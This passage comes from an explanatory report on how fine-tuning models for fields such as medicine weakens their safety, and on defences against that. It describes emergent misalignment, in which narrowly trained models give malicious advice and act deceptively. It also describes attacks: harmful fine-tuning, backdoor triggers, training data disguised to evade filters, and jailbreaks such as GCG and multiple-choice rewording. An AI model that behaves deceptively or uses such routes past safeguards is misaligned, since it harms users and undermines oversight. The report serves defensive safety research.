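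Unlike most comparisons, this one holds the starting model and its size constant. But it covers only two pairs of models from one developer, which made all its changes together, so the drop could come from the medical content, from training the models to reason at length, or from settings such as the learning rate. The test also measures resistance to a persistent manipulator. Across all 22 models, the median score fell from about 9.5 on the first turn to 5.5 on the third, so a hospital whose staff ask single, direct questions would see fewer failures than these averages suggest.

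*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (Nakao and Takemoto, 2026) covered more pairs and found a less consistent pattern. It tested 72 models as the planner of a simulated hospital robot. Each prompt contained a description of a patient room, a list of 11 actions the robot could take, and one of 270 harmful instructions, such as giving one patient the medication labelled for another. The model had to refuse or write a plan. GPT-5.4 judged whether the answer violated the American Medical Association's ethical principles. On average, the models violated them in 54.4 per cent of cases.

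The researchers could pair fourteen of the medical models with a general counterpart, and seven of these were safer than their counterparts. The average violation rate was 3.4 percentage points lower in the medical models, but if medical training had no consistent effect, a difference at least that large would still occur by chance almost half the time (p = 0.451).

The average hides differences between developers. The UltraMedical models consistently violated the principles less often than the Llama models they came from, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and the Aloe models violated them more often. Google's MedGemma was less safe than its counterpart at 4 billion parameters but safer at 27 billion.

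This was a weak test of whether medical training destroys safety, because many of the general models had little safety to lose. Most of the medical families derive from Llama, and every Llama model in the study had a violation rate above 60 per cent, averaging 80.7. Pairing a medical model with a general one also doesn't establish which version its developer started from. If it was the bare pretrained model, the medical version never had the safety training it seems to have lost. OpenAI's models both wrote the instructions and judged the answers, so the two steps may share blind spots, which the study's own check of 45 answers could easily have missed.

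Together, the two studies suggest that medical training often weakens a model's safety but does not have to. A hospital therefore can't infer much about a model's safety from the fact that it is "medical", and has to compare it with the model it was fine-tuned from. Nakao and Takemoto credit the UltraMedical result to deliberate design, but they did not test which part of its training made the difference.

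### Why harmless training has this effect

One explanation is that fine-tuning may teach the model to answer every question, because a field's dataset usually consists of questions and answers, with hardly any refusals. Qi and colleagues' examples that made the model more responsive fit this explanation well. Nakao and Takemoto offer a similar explanation for the medical models, whose developers optimised them to answer clinical questions.

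An experiment by Fraser and colleagues suggests that this explanation is incomplete. They kept the questions from their two datasets but had Llama-3.2-1B write new answers, then trained the model on those. Despite training on thousands of questions and answers, the model ended up only slightly less safe than before, and far safer than after training on the original answers. With one of the datasets, it was a little safer than before after the first epoch. A large loss of safety apparently requires answers that differ from what the model would have said anyway.

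That result is consistent with forgetting, in which new training overwrites what a model learned earlier. But it could also arise because a model already predicts its own answers well, so training on them hardly changes its weights and has little effect on its safety or anything else. Forgetting also doesn't easily explain why, in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, MMLU scores stayed level or rose slightly while safety collapsed. If the models were forgetting, they forgot how to refuse but kept their general knowledge.

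A conflict between what the task needs and what safety needs would explain why the loss is selective. Let g_task be the gradient for the field's data (the adjustments that would make the model fit them better), g_safe the gradient for a set of proper refusals, and η the learning rate. Each training step moves the weights by η × g_task. To a first approximation, this changes the model's error on the refusals by:

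ΔL_safe ≈ −η × (g_safe · g_task)

The product in brackets is positive when the two gradients point in broadly the same direction. Training on the task then also makes the model a little safer. When they point in opposing directions, the product is negative, and each step that improves the model's performance on the task makes its refusals worse.

Zhang and colleagues tracked the angle between the two gradients while training Llama. The gradients were strongly opposed when the training data was harmful. With maths and database queries, the cosine of the angle fluctuated around zero and was often negative. The conflict was therefore weak at any one step, but it could add up over thousands of steps, which would fit the rise between 5 and 20 epochs in the first table.

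The researchers also tested the explanation by intervening. Whenever the gradients conflicted, they removed the conflicting part from the task gradient before updating the weights. After five epochs of training on database queries, Llama's attack success rate was 0 per cent instead of 28.5, and its score on the task was nearly unchanged. (The next section covers how well such methods work as remedies.) This is the strongest evidence for any of the mechanisms, because removing the suspected cause also removed the effect. However, removing the conflict should only keep a model about as safe as it was at the start, and Mistral became safer. Its attack success rate after maths training was 1.8 per cent, down from 23.6 before any training. The method leaves in place any updates that happen to improve safety, which may explain the drop. If so, the result doesn't come from removing the conflict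 alone.

The same product can identify individual examples that damage safety. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) prove in *GradShield* that, for a small learning rate, it approximates how much safer the finished model would have been without a given example. This helps explain why a content filter can miss damaging data, since an example with harmless content can still move the weights in a direction that makes the model less safe. Fraser and colleagues cite earlier work in which the most damaging of these examples tended to contain lists, bullet points or mathematical formatting, all of which are probably common in the benefits agency's manuals.

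Another proposal is that safety is fragile because it depends on only a few of the directions in which a model's weights can change. Zhang and colleagues split each gradient into separate directions and ranked them by size. In Llama, the ten largest directions accounted for 85 per cent of the safety gradient, measured by squared length, compared with 45 per cent for maths and 35 per cent for database queries. The pattern was similar in Mistral and Qwen. One refusal was enough to recover most of the main safety directions.

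This concentration doesn't explain the damage by itself, however. In a matrix with 4,096 rows, a random update would put only about 10/4,096 of its squared length, or 0.24 per cent, into any ten directions. If task training moved the weights at random, it would be unlikely to do much damage to a safety mechanism confined to ten directions. So the few directions matter mainly when a conflict repeatedly pushes the weights along them. The concentration may also partly reflect the similar wording of refusals, since similarly worded examples would produce similar gradients.

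The remaining explanation is that safety training may mostly change the first few tokens of an answer, so later training could undo it by shifting those tokens slightly. A refusal usually opens with words like "I can't", and a model that starts this way seldom goes on to help. Hu, Huang and colleagues found that the difference between a model's scores for "I" and "Sure" as the first token clearly indicated lost safety. The score for "Sure" rose even when they trained the model on harmful answers that began "I can help", so it was not just copying the openings it had seen.

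Zhang and colleagues' results also allow a test of this explanation, because they included DeepAlign, a method that trains the model to return to a refusal even after an answer has started harmfully. After 20 epochs of database queries, Llama's attack success rate was 25.0 per cent with DeepAlign, 38.5 per cent with ordinary safety examples mixed into the data, and 45.0 per cent with no protection. Extending safety beyond the opening seems to help more than only adding safety examples. But 25 per cent is far above the original 1.5 per cent, so the opening tokens can't be the whole explanation either.

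These explanations are largely compatible, since gradient conflict describes how training damages the weights and a change in the opening tokens describes how that damage appears in the answers. Most of the direct evidence comes from models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, and it is unclear how well it applies to much larger ones.

### Emergent misalignment

A model that has lost its refusals complies with harmful requests. In emergent misalignment, a model trained on one narrow kind of bad output starts to misbehave on unrelated subjects, even when the user asks for nothing harmful.

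In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that fine-tuning a model on a narrow task can make it misaligned on unrelated ones, which they had discovered by accident. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of a user asking for code and receiving code with an undisclosed security flaw. When asked a selected set of open questions unrelated to code, the model gave misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time, while the original GPT-4o gave none. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) recounts that such models gave malicious advice, acted deceptively and expressed broadly hostile preferences.

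In the control experiments, training on secure code did not have this effect. Training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it for a security course mostly did not either. The insecure code was nearly identical with or without that request, so the model must have learned something about the intent behind it.

In 2025 Turner and colleagues produced the same effect without code by fine-tuning models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous advice on extreme sports. Some of their models gave misaligned answers up to 40 per cent of the time. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), the effect appears across model families, sizes and training methods, including LoRA at rank 1, the lowest possible rank. The rates are hard to compare between studies because they depend strongly on the questions researchers ask.

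The leading explanation is that the model has already learned something like a malicious character from the wide range of text in pretraining, and that narrow training on bad advice brings it out. *Follow the Gradient* describes research which found that models trained on different kinds of bad data develop a similar internal pattern of general misalignment. On this view, becoming bad in general is an easier and more stable way for a model to fit the data than learning to give bad advice only about, for example, dosages.

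*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) has the most direct evidence. Its researchers studied activations, the numbers a model computes while processing a text, and found a small set of directions that four unrelated fields shared before any fine-tuning. Removing these directions from the activations throughout training cut the rate of broad misalignment from 27.7 per cent to zero. When the researchers added them to a model that had received no bad training, up to 45.4 per cent of its answers became misaligned.

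*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) objects that such explanations depend on complicated manipulations of a model's internals that researchers define subjectively, and questions whether the broad effect is surprising given the original model. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used a model's activations before the narrow training to partly predict which questions it would answer badly afterwards. This is consistent with a tendency that existed before the training, but it doesn't show that the tendency amounts to a character.

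There is some evidence that emergent misalignment has a different mechanism from lost refusals. Zhang, Ma and colleagues preserved refusals by removing directions from the gradients. When the persona researchers removed their directions from the gradients instead of the activations, the change had no effect on misalignment. The two groups removed different directions and studied different failures, so the comparison is only suggestive, but a hospital should not assume that a method that protects refusals also prevents emergent misalignment.

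The two failures also need different tests. A set of harmful requests can reveal lost refusals, but it may miss a model that gives dangerous advice in response to an innocent question. To catch that, testers need ordinary open-ended questions from outside the training field. These experiments train models on mostly bad advice, which most hospitals would never do, but old hospital records do contain errors. In the persona experiments, spreading a fixed amount of bad data over more fields increased broad misalignment, so a hospital can't assume its errors are harmless just because they are scattered across departments.

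### How much depends on the measurement

Some of the reported safety losses may reflect the test more than the model. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026), which shares several authors with the Fraser study, makes the best case for this objection. The researchers trained four models on five harmless datasets, with several LoRA settings for each, and evaluated them on 1,840 unsafe requests from four sources.

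Harmful answers generally became more common in the first two epochs and then less common again, for reasons the researchers could not explain. An organisation would normally deploy the version that does best on its task, which was usually a late one. These are the shares of harmful answers from those versions, for the two datasets that required written reasoning:

| Model | Before | After maths | After science questions |
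|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 9.4% | 11.2% | 10.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.1% | 6.9% | 3.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 27.0% | 8.5% | 14.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.8% | 7.0% | 5.7% |

Four of the eight figures rose, each by less than two points, and the other four fell. For Llama-3.1-8B after maths training, the rise amounts to about 33 more harmful answers out of 1,840. Even the direction of the change depends on the test, since the final versions of that model looked considerably safer than the original on one of the four sets of requests and less safe on another.

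Results also depend on how a study defines failure. Fraser and colleagues counted how often a model fulfilled an unsafe request, whereas Vishnubhotla and colleagues mainly counted how often its answer was harmful. An answer can be counted as fulfilling an unsafe request without being harmful. In one of Fraser and colleagues' tests, a user asked for insults to use on a relative over politics, and the scoring model counted a vague remark about the economy as fulfilling the request. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B on general instructions and applied both measures, the share of harmful answers fell between the first and last epochs, while the share of fulfilled requests rose.

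Chance also affects whether a model fulfils an unsafe request. In the most extreme case in the Fraser study, a model fulfilled 73 or 82 per cent of the unsafe requests depending only on the random seed. One model refused to write abuse about foreign students on one attempt and wrote it on another. The section on testing covers how many repetitions a fair test needs.

The objection is a good reason to ignore small changes, including most of those in the table above, but a much weaker reason to dismiss the large ones. A rise from 1.5 to 45 per cent is far outside the variation between seeds, and Fraser and colleagues found an increase in every combination of open model and dataset, with all five seeds. The most reasonable reading is that harmless training sometimes damages safety badly, sometimes barely damages it and occasionally improves it, and that nobody can yet predict which will happen.

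Automatic scoring can also fail completely on models that give very short answers. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on multiple-choice science questions, the model learned to reply with a single letter, and it did so even when they sent it unsafe requests. The classifier rated 48.7 per cent of the answers from the most accurate version as harmful, although many were a meaningless "B" or "C". If the benefits agency trained its assistant to reply only "eligible" or "not eligible", a standard safety test could produce similarly meaningless scores. The researchers suggest rewriting the unsafe requests in the format the model will use. They also point to research in which turning a harmful request into a multiple-choice question got past a model's refusals, so a narrow answer format can also hide a real weakness.

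## Methods that keep safety intact during and after fine-tuning

Nobody can yet predict whether a harmless training run will damage a model's safety, so the benefits agency needs ways to prevent the damage or repair it afterwards. The available methods differ mainly in when they act, which determines who can use them. Only the base model's developer can prepare the model before anyone fine-tunes it. During fine-tuning, whoever runs the training chooses the method, which is the agency if it downloaded the weights and the provider if it uses a service. After training, anyone who holds the weights can try to repair them.

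### Preparing the base model

During safety training, a developer can add protection that should help the model keep more of its safety in later training, without knowing what data that training will use. This requires harmful requests paired with refusals and, for some methods, harmful requests paired with harmful answers.

Vaccine, one such method, works on the model's activations. At each step of safety training, the software works out which small shift in the activations would most weaken the refusals, applies that shift, and trains the model to refuse anyway. Booster instead rehearses an attack on the weights:

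1. It computes g_h, the gradient for a batch of harmful examples, which gives the direction an attacker's training would take.
2. It takes a small trial step in that direction and computes the gradient again, which gives g_h′.
3. It restores the weights and updates them with g_s + λ(g_h − g_h′), where g_s is the gradient for the refusals and λ sets the strength of the protection.

The term in brackets approximates the gradient of the trial step's progress. Training steps go against the gradient, so this step moves the model towards weights from which harmful training makes slow progress.

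Akram, Yenugu and colleagues (2026), in *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?*, combined the two methods. Each training step then takes about four times as much computing as in ordinary safety training, but the developer pays this once and later users pay nothing. The researchers protected Llama-2-7B, which Meta released in 2023, and then fine-tuned it on data that included harmful examples. The combination led to the least harmful text, with a score of 0.315 on OpenAI's moderation classifier. However, a version with only Booster's protection refused more often, on 50 per cent of the test prompts. (A model can produce fairly harmless text without refusing much if it answers harmful requests vaguely.)

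Akram and colleagues used ten prompts and one run per version, which is too little evidence for a developer to choose between the methods. A 50 per cent refusal rate means five refusals, and the true rate could plausibly be between about 20 and 80 per cent. A stronger Vaccine component reduced harmful content fairly clearly, but a stronger Booster component had no consistent effect on refusals. The researchers describe the trade-off as an observed pattern and do not claim statistical support for it. The trade-off may also not hold for newer or larger models.

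The agency can't easily add this protection itself because it would have to repeat the developer's safety training. It could look for a base model that already has the protection, but the Future of Life Institute found none among the published models it listed.

### Mixing in safety examples

The simplest defence during fine-tuning is to add harmful requests with proper refusals to the field's data. Training then minimises:

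L = L_task + λ L_safe

A loss measures how badly the model predicts a set of examples. L_task is the loss on the agency's manuals and decisions, L_safe is the loss on the refusals, and λ, which is unrelated to Booster's λ, sets how much the refusals count. The adapted model learns the field's material while still training on refusals.

In a comparison by Zhang and colleagues, adding 1,000 safety examples raised training time from 1.26 to 1.66 GPU hours. The method also suits customers of a fine-tuning service, who control the examples but not the training procedure.

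λ is hard to choose. If it is too small, fine-tuning still weakens the model's refusals, and if it is too large, the model learns less of its task or becomes overcautious. Zhang and colleagues found that the workable range depends on the task. It was fairly wide for database queries but narrow for maths, and for some pairs of tasks the ranges barely overlapped. The agency therefore can't copy a setting that worked for somebody else.

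The protection also weakens with longer training. When the researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100 harmful examples mixed with safety examples, its attack success rate was 25.4 per cent after five epochs and 64.7 per cent after 20.

Results vary just as much with the kind of bad data. Hu and colleagues, who developed GradShield, tested mixing against three sets of 100 bad examples, each combined with ordinary dialogue summaries. The attack success rate was 0 per cent with conversations from a collection of attempts to provoke a model, 8 per cent with examples that taught the model to see itself as an obedient agent, and 93 per cent with harmful questions and direct answers. Without any defence, the rate for that last set was 98 per cent.

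### Penalising departure from the original model

Training can also penalise the model for moving away from the original. The usual measure of the distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL:

KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref) = Σ_y π_θ(y | x) × log [π_θ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

Here π_θ(y | x) is the probability that the model being trained gives answer y to request x, and π_ref(y | x) is the probability that the original model does. The sum runs over all possible answers. The software multiplies this term by a weight β and adds it to the task loss.

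Suppose the original model refuses a dangerous request 90 per cent of the time. If training lowers the refusal rate to 80 per cent, the penalty is 0.04, and if it lowers the rate to 50 per cent, the penalty is 0.51. The second drop is four times as large as the first, but its penalty is more than eleven times as large, so training can make small changes with little penalty while large ones are strongly discouraged.

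The method needs the original model's predictions for every training example, which the software can compute once and store. Its main weakness is that it normally measures the distance only on requests in the training data. If those all concern entitlement rules, the penalty directly protects only answers about those rules, and it protects refusals indirectly, to the extent that the same weights produce both. A fixed penalty also limits useful changes, not just harmful ones.

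Goel, Maji and Mazumder (2026), in *Learning to Stay Safe*, addressed the second problem by varying the penalty with the estimated risk of the training data:

L = (1 − β_t) L_task + β_t L_KL

β_t = β_min + (β_max − β_min) × s_t

L_KL is the average KL over the batch at step t, and s_t is that batch's risk score, from 0 to 1. If β is limited to between 0.1 and 0.9, for example, a batch with a score of 0.05 gets a β of 0.14, so the model learns almost freely. A batch with a score of 0.95 gets a β of 0.86, which keeps the model close to the original.

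The score can come from another language model that rates the answers, or from a small classifier that reads the model's activations before the model starts to answer. The classifier needs much less compute. Given one harmful and one harmless request, it rates the harmful one as riskier more than 90 per cent of the time.

The researchers fine-tuned five models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, only on 300 harmful examples for 20 epochs. Attack success rates were 96 to 97 per cent after ordinary training, 4 to 14 per cent with a fixed constraint and 2 to 9 per cent with the adaptive penalty. Averaged over five safety benchmarks, the harmfulness score was 0.629 after ordinary training, 0.089 with the fixed constraint and 0.065 with the adaptive penalty.

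The fixed constraint thus achieved about 96 per cent of the improvement. Goel and colleagues suggest that safety and usefulness conflict only because training objectives do not adapt, but these safety scores provide little support for that claim. An adaptive penalty could still be worthwhile if it lets a model learn harmless material better, and the researchers report competitive results on general instructions and maths.

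The adaptive penalty had a clearer advantage against backdoors. In four of the five models, ordinary training on poisoned data made a planted trigger work on 90 to 95 per cent of harmful requests. The fixed constraint reduced this to between 21 and 46 per cent, and the adaptive penalty to between 4 and 18 per cent.

The adaptive penalty depends on an accurate risk score, though. When the training examples taught obedience, the two Qwen models complied with about 16 per cent of harmful requests even with the penalty, up from about 4 per cent before training, possibly because such examples contain little that looks dangerous. A score that is too high would hurt the child-protection office mentioned earlier, whose violent case files could be scored as risky although they are what the model most needs to learn.

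### Dropping the examples that do the damage

GradShield removes harmful examples from the training data, but it judges them by their effect on the weights instead of their content. For each training example x, the software computes:

score(x) = g_x · ∇S

g_x is the gradient of the loss on that example. S measures how strongly the model prefers to start its answer to a harmful test request with "I", as in "I can't", over "Sure". ∇S is the direction in which the weights would have to move to strengthen that preference. Since a training step goes against g_x, a positive score means that the example pushes the model away from refusing.

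The whole procedure has three stages:

1. Fine-tune on all the data and run a safety test. If the model passes, keep it.
2. If it fails, score every example. Fit one or two bell curves to the scores, use them to set a cut-off, and drop the examples above it.
3. Retrain the original model on the remaining examples and test both safety and task quality. If either is too low, move the cut-off and repeat.

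Scoring takes about as long as one epoch of training. Hu and colleagues count this as a 25 per cent overhead on a typical run of four epochs, but that figure leaves out the retraining. If the first model fails the test, the agency uses about nine epochs' worth of computing time instead of four, though it uses almost no extra time if the model passes.

When Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was fine-tuned on 1,000 dialogue summaries and 100 harmful examples, filtering the data with GradShield reduced the attack success rate from 98 to 1 per cent without making the model's summaries worse. Filtering with OpenAI's moderation tool left the rate at 75 per cent, and filtering with Llama Guard, a content classifier, left it at 7 per cent. But on the examples that taught obedience, the rate was 53 per cent with Llama Guard and 1 per cent with GradShield.

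Heavily contaminated data needed a second round. When half the examples were harmful, the attack success rate was 26 per cent after the first cut-off and 1 per cent after the second. When 90 per cent were harmful, the rate was still 25 per cent after two rounds, so the paper's summary overstates the result when it puts the rate consistently below 6 per cent.

The procedure works only if its safety test catches every failure that matters. Hu and colleagues therefore exclude backdoors and training data written in code, both of which can get past such a test. It is also unclear how much GradShield would help with the accidental damage described in the previous section. In the GradShield experiments, a distinct group of bad examples caused the damage, but thousands of ordinary database queries might each do a tiny amount of damage. Dropping the worst few would then achieve little, and dropping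 many would remove what the model is supposed to learn.

### Removing the conflict from each training step

Zhang and colleagues keep every example and remove only the part of each update that conflicts with safety. The calculation is easy to follow in a model with just two weights. Suppose the gradients are:

g_task = (3, −2)

g_safe = (0, 1)

By the approximation in the previous section, a plain training step with learning rate η raises the safety loss by −η × (g_safe · g_task) = 2η and lowers the task loss by η × (3² + 2²) = 13η.

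Because the two gradients conflict, the software subtracts the part of the task gradient that lies along the safety gradient:

(3, −2) − (−2) × (0, 1) = (3, 0)

If the step follows (3, 0) instead, the safety loss stays the same to a first approximation, because (0, 1) · (3, 0) = 0. The task loss falls at a rate of (3, −2) · (3, 0) = 9, so the model keeps 9/13, or about 69 per cent, of its progress on the task.

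Mixing in safety examples with λ = 2 would have produced the same step, since (3, −2) + 2 × (0, 1) is also (3, 0). But the conflict changes between steps, so a fixed λ is sometimes too weak and sometimes stronger than necessary. Projection recalculates the correction at each step and leaves the task gradient unchanged when there is no conflict.

A real model loses far less progress than 31 per cent, because it has many more directions in which to learn. For each weight matrix, the researchers arrange the safety gradient as a matrix too, find its main directions, and remove those from the task gradient:

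G = G_task − U Uᵀ G_task

The columns of U are the main safety directions, usually about ten. The method needs only one safety example, in which a user asks how to bypass safety checks and the assistant declines. It took 28 per cent more GPU time than plain fine-tuning. Removing 100 or more directions noticeably lowered Llama's accuracy in maths.

The researchers also prove that projection barely slows learning, but the proof assumes that the safety directions are random relative to the task. That is an odd assumption for a method meant to handle a systematic conflict, so the nearly unchanged task scores are better evidence.

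Projection also worked when the training data consisted of 100 harmful examples. Llama's attack success rate after fine-tuning was 1.9 per cent with projection and 95.5 per cent without it. Mistral's was 24.0 per cent with projection and 98.5 per cent without, but its rate before fine-tuning was already 23.6 per cent. Projection thus kept each model about as safe as it had been, which is of limited use if the base model was not very safe.

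The guarantee holds only for small steps. Suppose the safety loss in the two-weight model is w₂ + w₁²/2 and both weights start at zero, so the gradient is again (0, 1). The projected step moves w₁ to −3η, which raises the safety loss by 4.5η². The rise is 0.00045 for η = 0.01 and 0.045 for η = 0.1, so a step ten times as long raises the loss a hundred times as much. Zhang and colleagues prove a bound of the same form, in which the possible rise per step grows with the square of the learning rate. Smaller steps reduce the total drift but make training slower.

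Projection also gives no guarantee for harms missing from the safety data. Suppose that, in the same model, examples of keeping claimants' files confidential have the gradient (−1, 0). The projected step raises the loss on those examples at a rate of 3, the same rate as the plain step. In the researchers' tests, a safety example about one kind of harm did not always protect against others, while a general refusal worked well across the kinds they tried, such as malware and fraud. They did not test failures such as a wrong appeal deadline or a drug overdose, which a model does not avoid by refusing. The agency would need to write its own safety examples for such failures.

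### Repairing the weights afterwards

An organisation can try to repair a model's weights directly if it discovers the damage to safety only after training, or if it downloaded a medical or legal model that somebody else trained. Antidote, for example, removes changes that appear harmful and needs only a handful of safety examples.

SPECTRA, which Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, transfers a refusal signal from the original model to the adapted one. It needs both models and some harmful and harmless prompts, but no further training:

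1. Run the original model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts and subtract the average activations for the harmless ones from those for the harmful ones. Do this at different layers and positions in the text. From the results, pick the direction r that works best as a switch, so that removing it suppresses refusals and adding it causes them.
2. Run the adapted model on harmful prompts and find the directions in which a weight matrix W produces most of its output. Let Π be the operation that keeps only the part of an output in those directions.
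3. Replace W with:

W′ = W + α r rᵀ Π W

The number α sets the strength of the repair. If W used to turn an input into the output h, W′ now produces:

h′ = h + α (rᵀ Π h) r

The quantity in brackets measures how much of the refusal signal the output already contains. The repair adds more of the signal if there is already a lot, as there should be for a harmful request, and barely changes the output if there is hardly any. The added matrix has rank 1, so the agency could store it in a small separate file, as with LoRA, and remove it if the repair causes problems.

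Chhabra and colleagues repaired five publicly available models, three adapted from Llama-2-7B-chat and two from Google's Gemma-2-9B-it. The table shows attack success rates before and after the repair, first for harmful requests from the model's own field and then for GCG, an automated jailbreak. The last column shows the change in how often the model refused ordinary instructions.

| Original model | Field | Harmful requests from the field | GCG jailbreak | False refusals |
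|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | Medicine | 28.8% → 11.6% | 31% → 6% | +0.2 points |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | Law | 17.0% → 6.5% | 66% → 43% | −0.8 points |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | Finance | 8.5% → 7.1% | 62% → 47% | +0.1 points |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | Medicine | 20.0% → 5.4% | 36% → 0% | +0.3 points |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | Finance | 71.8% → 7.0% | 66% → 1% | +1.3 points |

The gains were uneven. On requests from its own field, the finance version of Llama improved by only two prompts out of 142. The finance version of Gemma improved most, but its score on a test of yes-or-no questions also fell the most, from 91 to 86 per cent. Another jailbreak, TAP, succeeded against it on 10 per cent of requests after the repair, up from 8. The results on field-specific requests are probably more convincing than those on the general tests, because some of the prompts the researchers used to find the refusal direction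 came from the same collection as the general tests.

The small change in false refusals is encouraging, since strengthening refusals often increases false ones too. SafeMERGE, a repair that blends selected layers of the adapted model with safer ones, raised false refusals by 11 to 19 points in the same comparison. However, the researchers measured false refusals with 1,000 general instructions, so a hospital would have to test separately whether the repaired model still answers a toxicologist who asks about lethal doses.

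SPECTRA can strengthen a signal only if some of it is left, because otherwise the quantity in brackets is close to zero and the repair does nothing. In the medical version of Llama, fine-tuning had weakened the signal by only about a quarter. An agency that started from a bare pretrained model would probably have no useful refusal direction to transfer. Each model also needed its own settings, so an agency should choose them with one set of test prompts and check the result with another.

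### How the methods compare

These experiments used different models and data, so their figures do not show which method is best. But Zhang and colleagues compared ten defences under the same conditions, training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for five epochs on a mixture of school maths problems and 100 harmful examples. The table shows five of the ten. DeepAlign, introduced in the previous section, trains the model to return to a refusal after a harmful opening.

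| Method | When it acts | Attack success rate | Maths accuracy | GPU hours | Safety examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | – | 97.4% | 84.9% | 1.26 | 0 |
| Vaccine | Before | 27.4% | 80.5% | 2.85 | 1,000 |
| Mixing in safety examples | During | 29.4% | 82.7% | 1.66 | 1,000 |
| DeepAlign | During | 1.5% | 83.6% | 1.98 | 256 |
| Gradient projection | During | 0.0% | 84.7% | 1.61 | 1 |
| Antidote | After | 15.3% | 81.0% | 1.30 | 5 |

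Gradient projection has the best safety and accuracy, but its inventors ran the comparison, and researchers tend to tune their own method more carefully than its rivals. The hours for Vaccine are also a little misleading for an organisation adapting a model, because the base model's developer would spend the extra hours, and only once.

Goel and colleagues tested some of the same defences and found them much weaker. Attack success rates were 86 to 89 per cent with Vaccine and 59 to 64 per cent with Antidote. Their test was harsher, with three times as many harmful examples, four times as many epochs and no ordinary data, which probably explains much of the gap. A published success rate for a defence therefore means little unless the amount and kind of training used in the test are also reported.

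### Accidental loss and deliberate attacks

Researchers disagree about how far such defences can stop someone who wants an unsafe model. Several of these papers present their methods as protection against attackers, and the low attack success rates on purely harmful data seem to support that. But Zhang and colleagues assume that the provider runs the training and the attacker can only upload examples to its fine-tuning service.

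Someone who has downloaded a model's weights can train it without the penalty, the filter or the projection. They can also further train a model that an organisation repaired with SPECTRA before publishing it. Only protection in the base model's own weights still applies, and Vaccine, which works that way, left attack success rates of 27 per cent in one comparison and almost 90 per cent in the other. Removing dangerous knowledge from the pretraining data has held out much longer, but it does not preserve a model's willingness to refuse. For published weights, none of these methods looks like a serious obstacle to a determined adversary.

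Attackers can adapt even when the provider controls the training. An, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Against Harmful Supervision Hidden in Benign Samples*, show that attackers can disguise harmful training data so that filters which judge whole examples miss much of it. Their proposed defence compares the predictions of a safe and an unsafe reference model for each token, and suppresses learning where the unsafe model assigns a much higher probability. They call their attack a stress test and do not claim that it evades every detector. Chhabra and colleagues expect that a sufficiently adaptive attack could get round SPECTRA.

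A provider can still benefit from an imperfect defence, because many customers who damage a model's safety presumably do so by accident. The benefits agency is in an even better position, because it runs the training itself and has no reason to switch the defences off. The insider from its threat model can add bad examples but cannot change the training software, which is close to what these papers assume. For accidental damage, the best evidence comes from tests of projection on maths and database queries and of SPECTRA on models that other people had adapted. This evidence is good for models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, although each method's inventors did the testing.

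An agency with few engineers would probably do best to start by mixing safety examples into its fine-tuning data, which requires no change to its training software, and then run the same safety tests on the adapted model and the original. If the adapted model is clearly less safe, the agency can retrain it with projection or apply SPECTRA, then repeat the tests.

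## Training a model to follow the safety rules of a field

A model can refuse to explain how to build a bomb and still tell a nurse to give a patient a dangerous dose, reveal what a client told a lawyer in confidence, or recommend a risky fund to someone retiring next year. The methods in the previous section preserve whatever safety training the base model had, but they don't teach it the rules of a profession, so the organisation adapting the model has to add those.

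A ministry that runs only a general safety test can wrongly conclude that a specialised model is safe. Chhabra and colleagues tested their medical and legal versions of Llama-2-7B-chat before the repair described earlier, and neither complied with any of 100 general harmful requests. However, the medical model complied with 28.8 per cent of harmful medical requests, and the legal model with 17.0 per cent of harmful legal requests.

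Even those medical requests were ones a model should refuse, but many failures in a field begin with a reasonable question. PatientSafetyBench, one of the tests used in *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026), contains 466 questions from a patient's point of view. Its risk categories include misdiagnosis and overconfidence, health misinformation, and practising medicine without a licence. *RxSafeBench* (2025) tests medication safety in simulated consultations and concludes that models still fall short of what clinical use requires.

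### From a professional rule to training data

Professional codes are written for people who already know how to do the job. The American Medical Association's Principles of Medical Ethics, for example, call for competent care, but a model can't learn much from that until someone spells out what competence requires in a particular situation. When prescribing for children, it includes taking body weight into account, because many of their doses depend on it.

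The hospital first rewrites the principle as a rule that someone could check. For a medicine dosed by weight, the model must not state a dose for a particular child unless the request or the record contains a recent weight. If the weight is missing, the model should ask for it and give the amount per kilogram. Suppose the dose is 15 mg per kilogram and a model guesses from a child's age that she weighs 20 kg. It would recommend 300 mg. If she weighs 14 kg, the right dose is 210 mg, so the model's dose would be 43 per cent too high.

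Next, staff turn the rule into cases:

| Request | Correct behaviour |
|---|---|
| A dose for a five-year-old, with no weight | Ask for the weight and give the amount per kilogram |
| The same, with a weight of 14 kg measured today | Give 210 mg |
| The usual amount per kilogram, with no patient mentioned | Answer the question |
| A dose for a child whose last recorded weight is 14 months old | Ask for a new weight |
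| A rough dose, from a nurse who is in a hurry and has no weight | Ask for the weight |

A model trained only on requests that omit the patient's weight could learn to ask for it every time, so training cases that should get a direct answer are just as important. The test cases should involve different medicines from the training cases, because otherwise the model could score well just by memorising which drug names should prompt a question.

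A language model can draft test prompts quickly, but people have to sort them. Chhabra and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro write 2,000 candidate prompts each for law and finance, then selected 201 for law and 142 for finance by hand.

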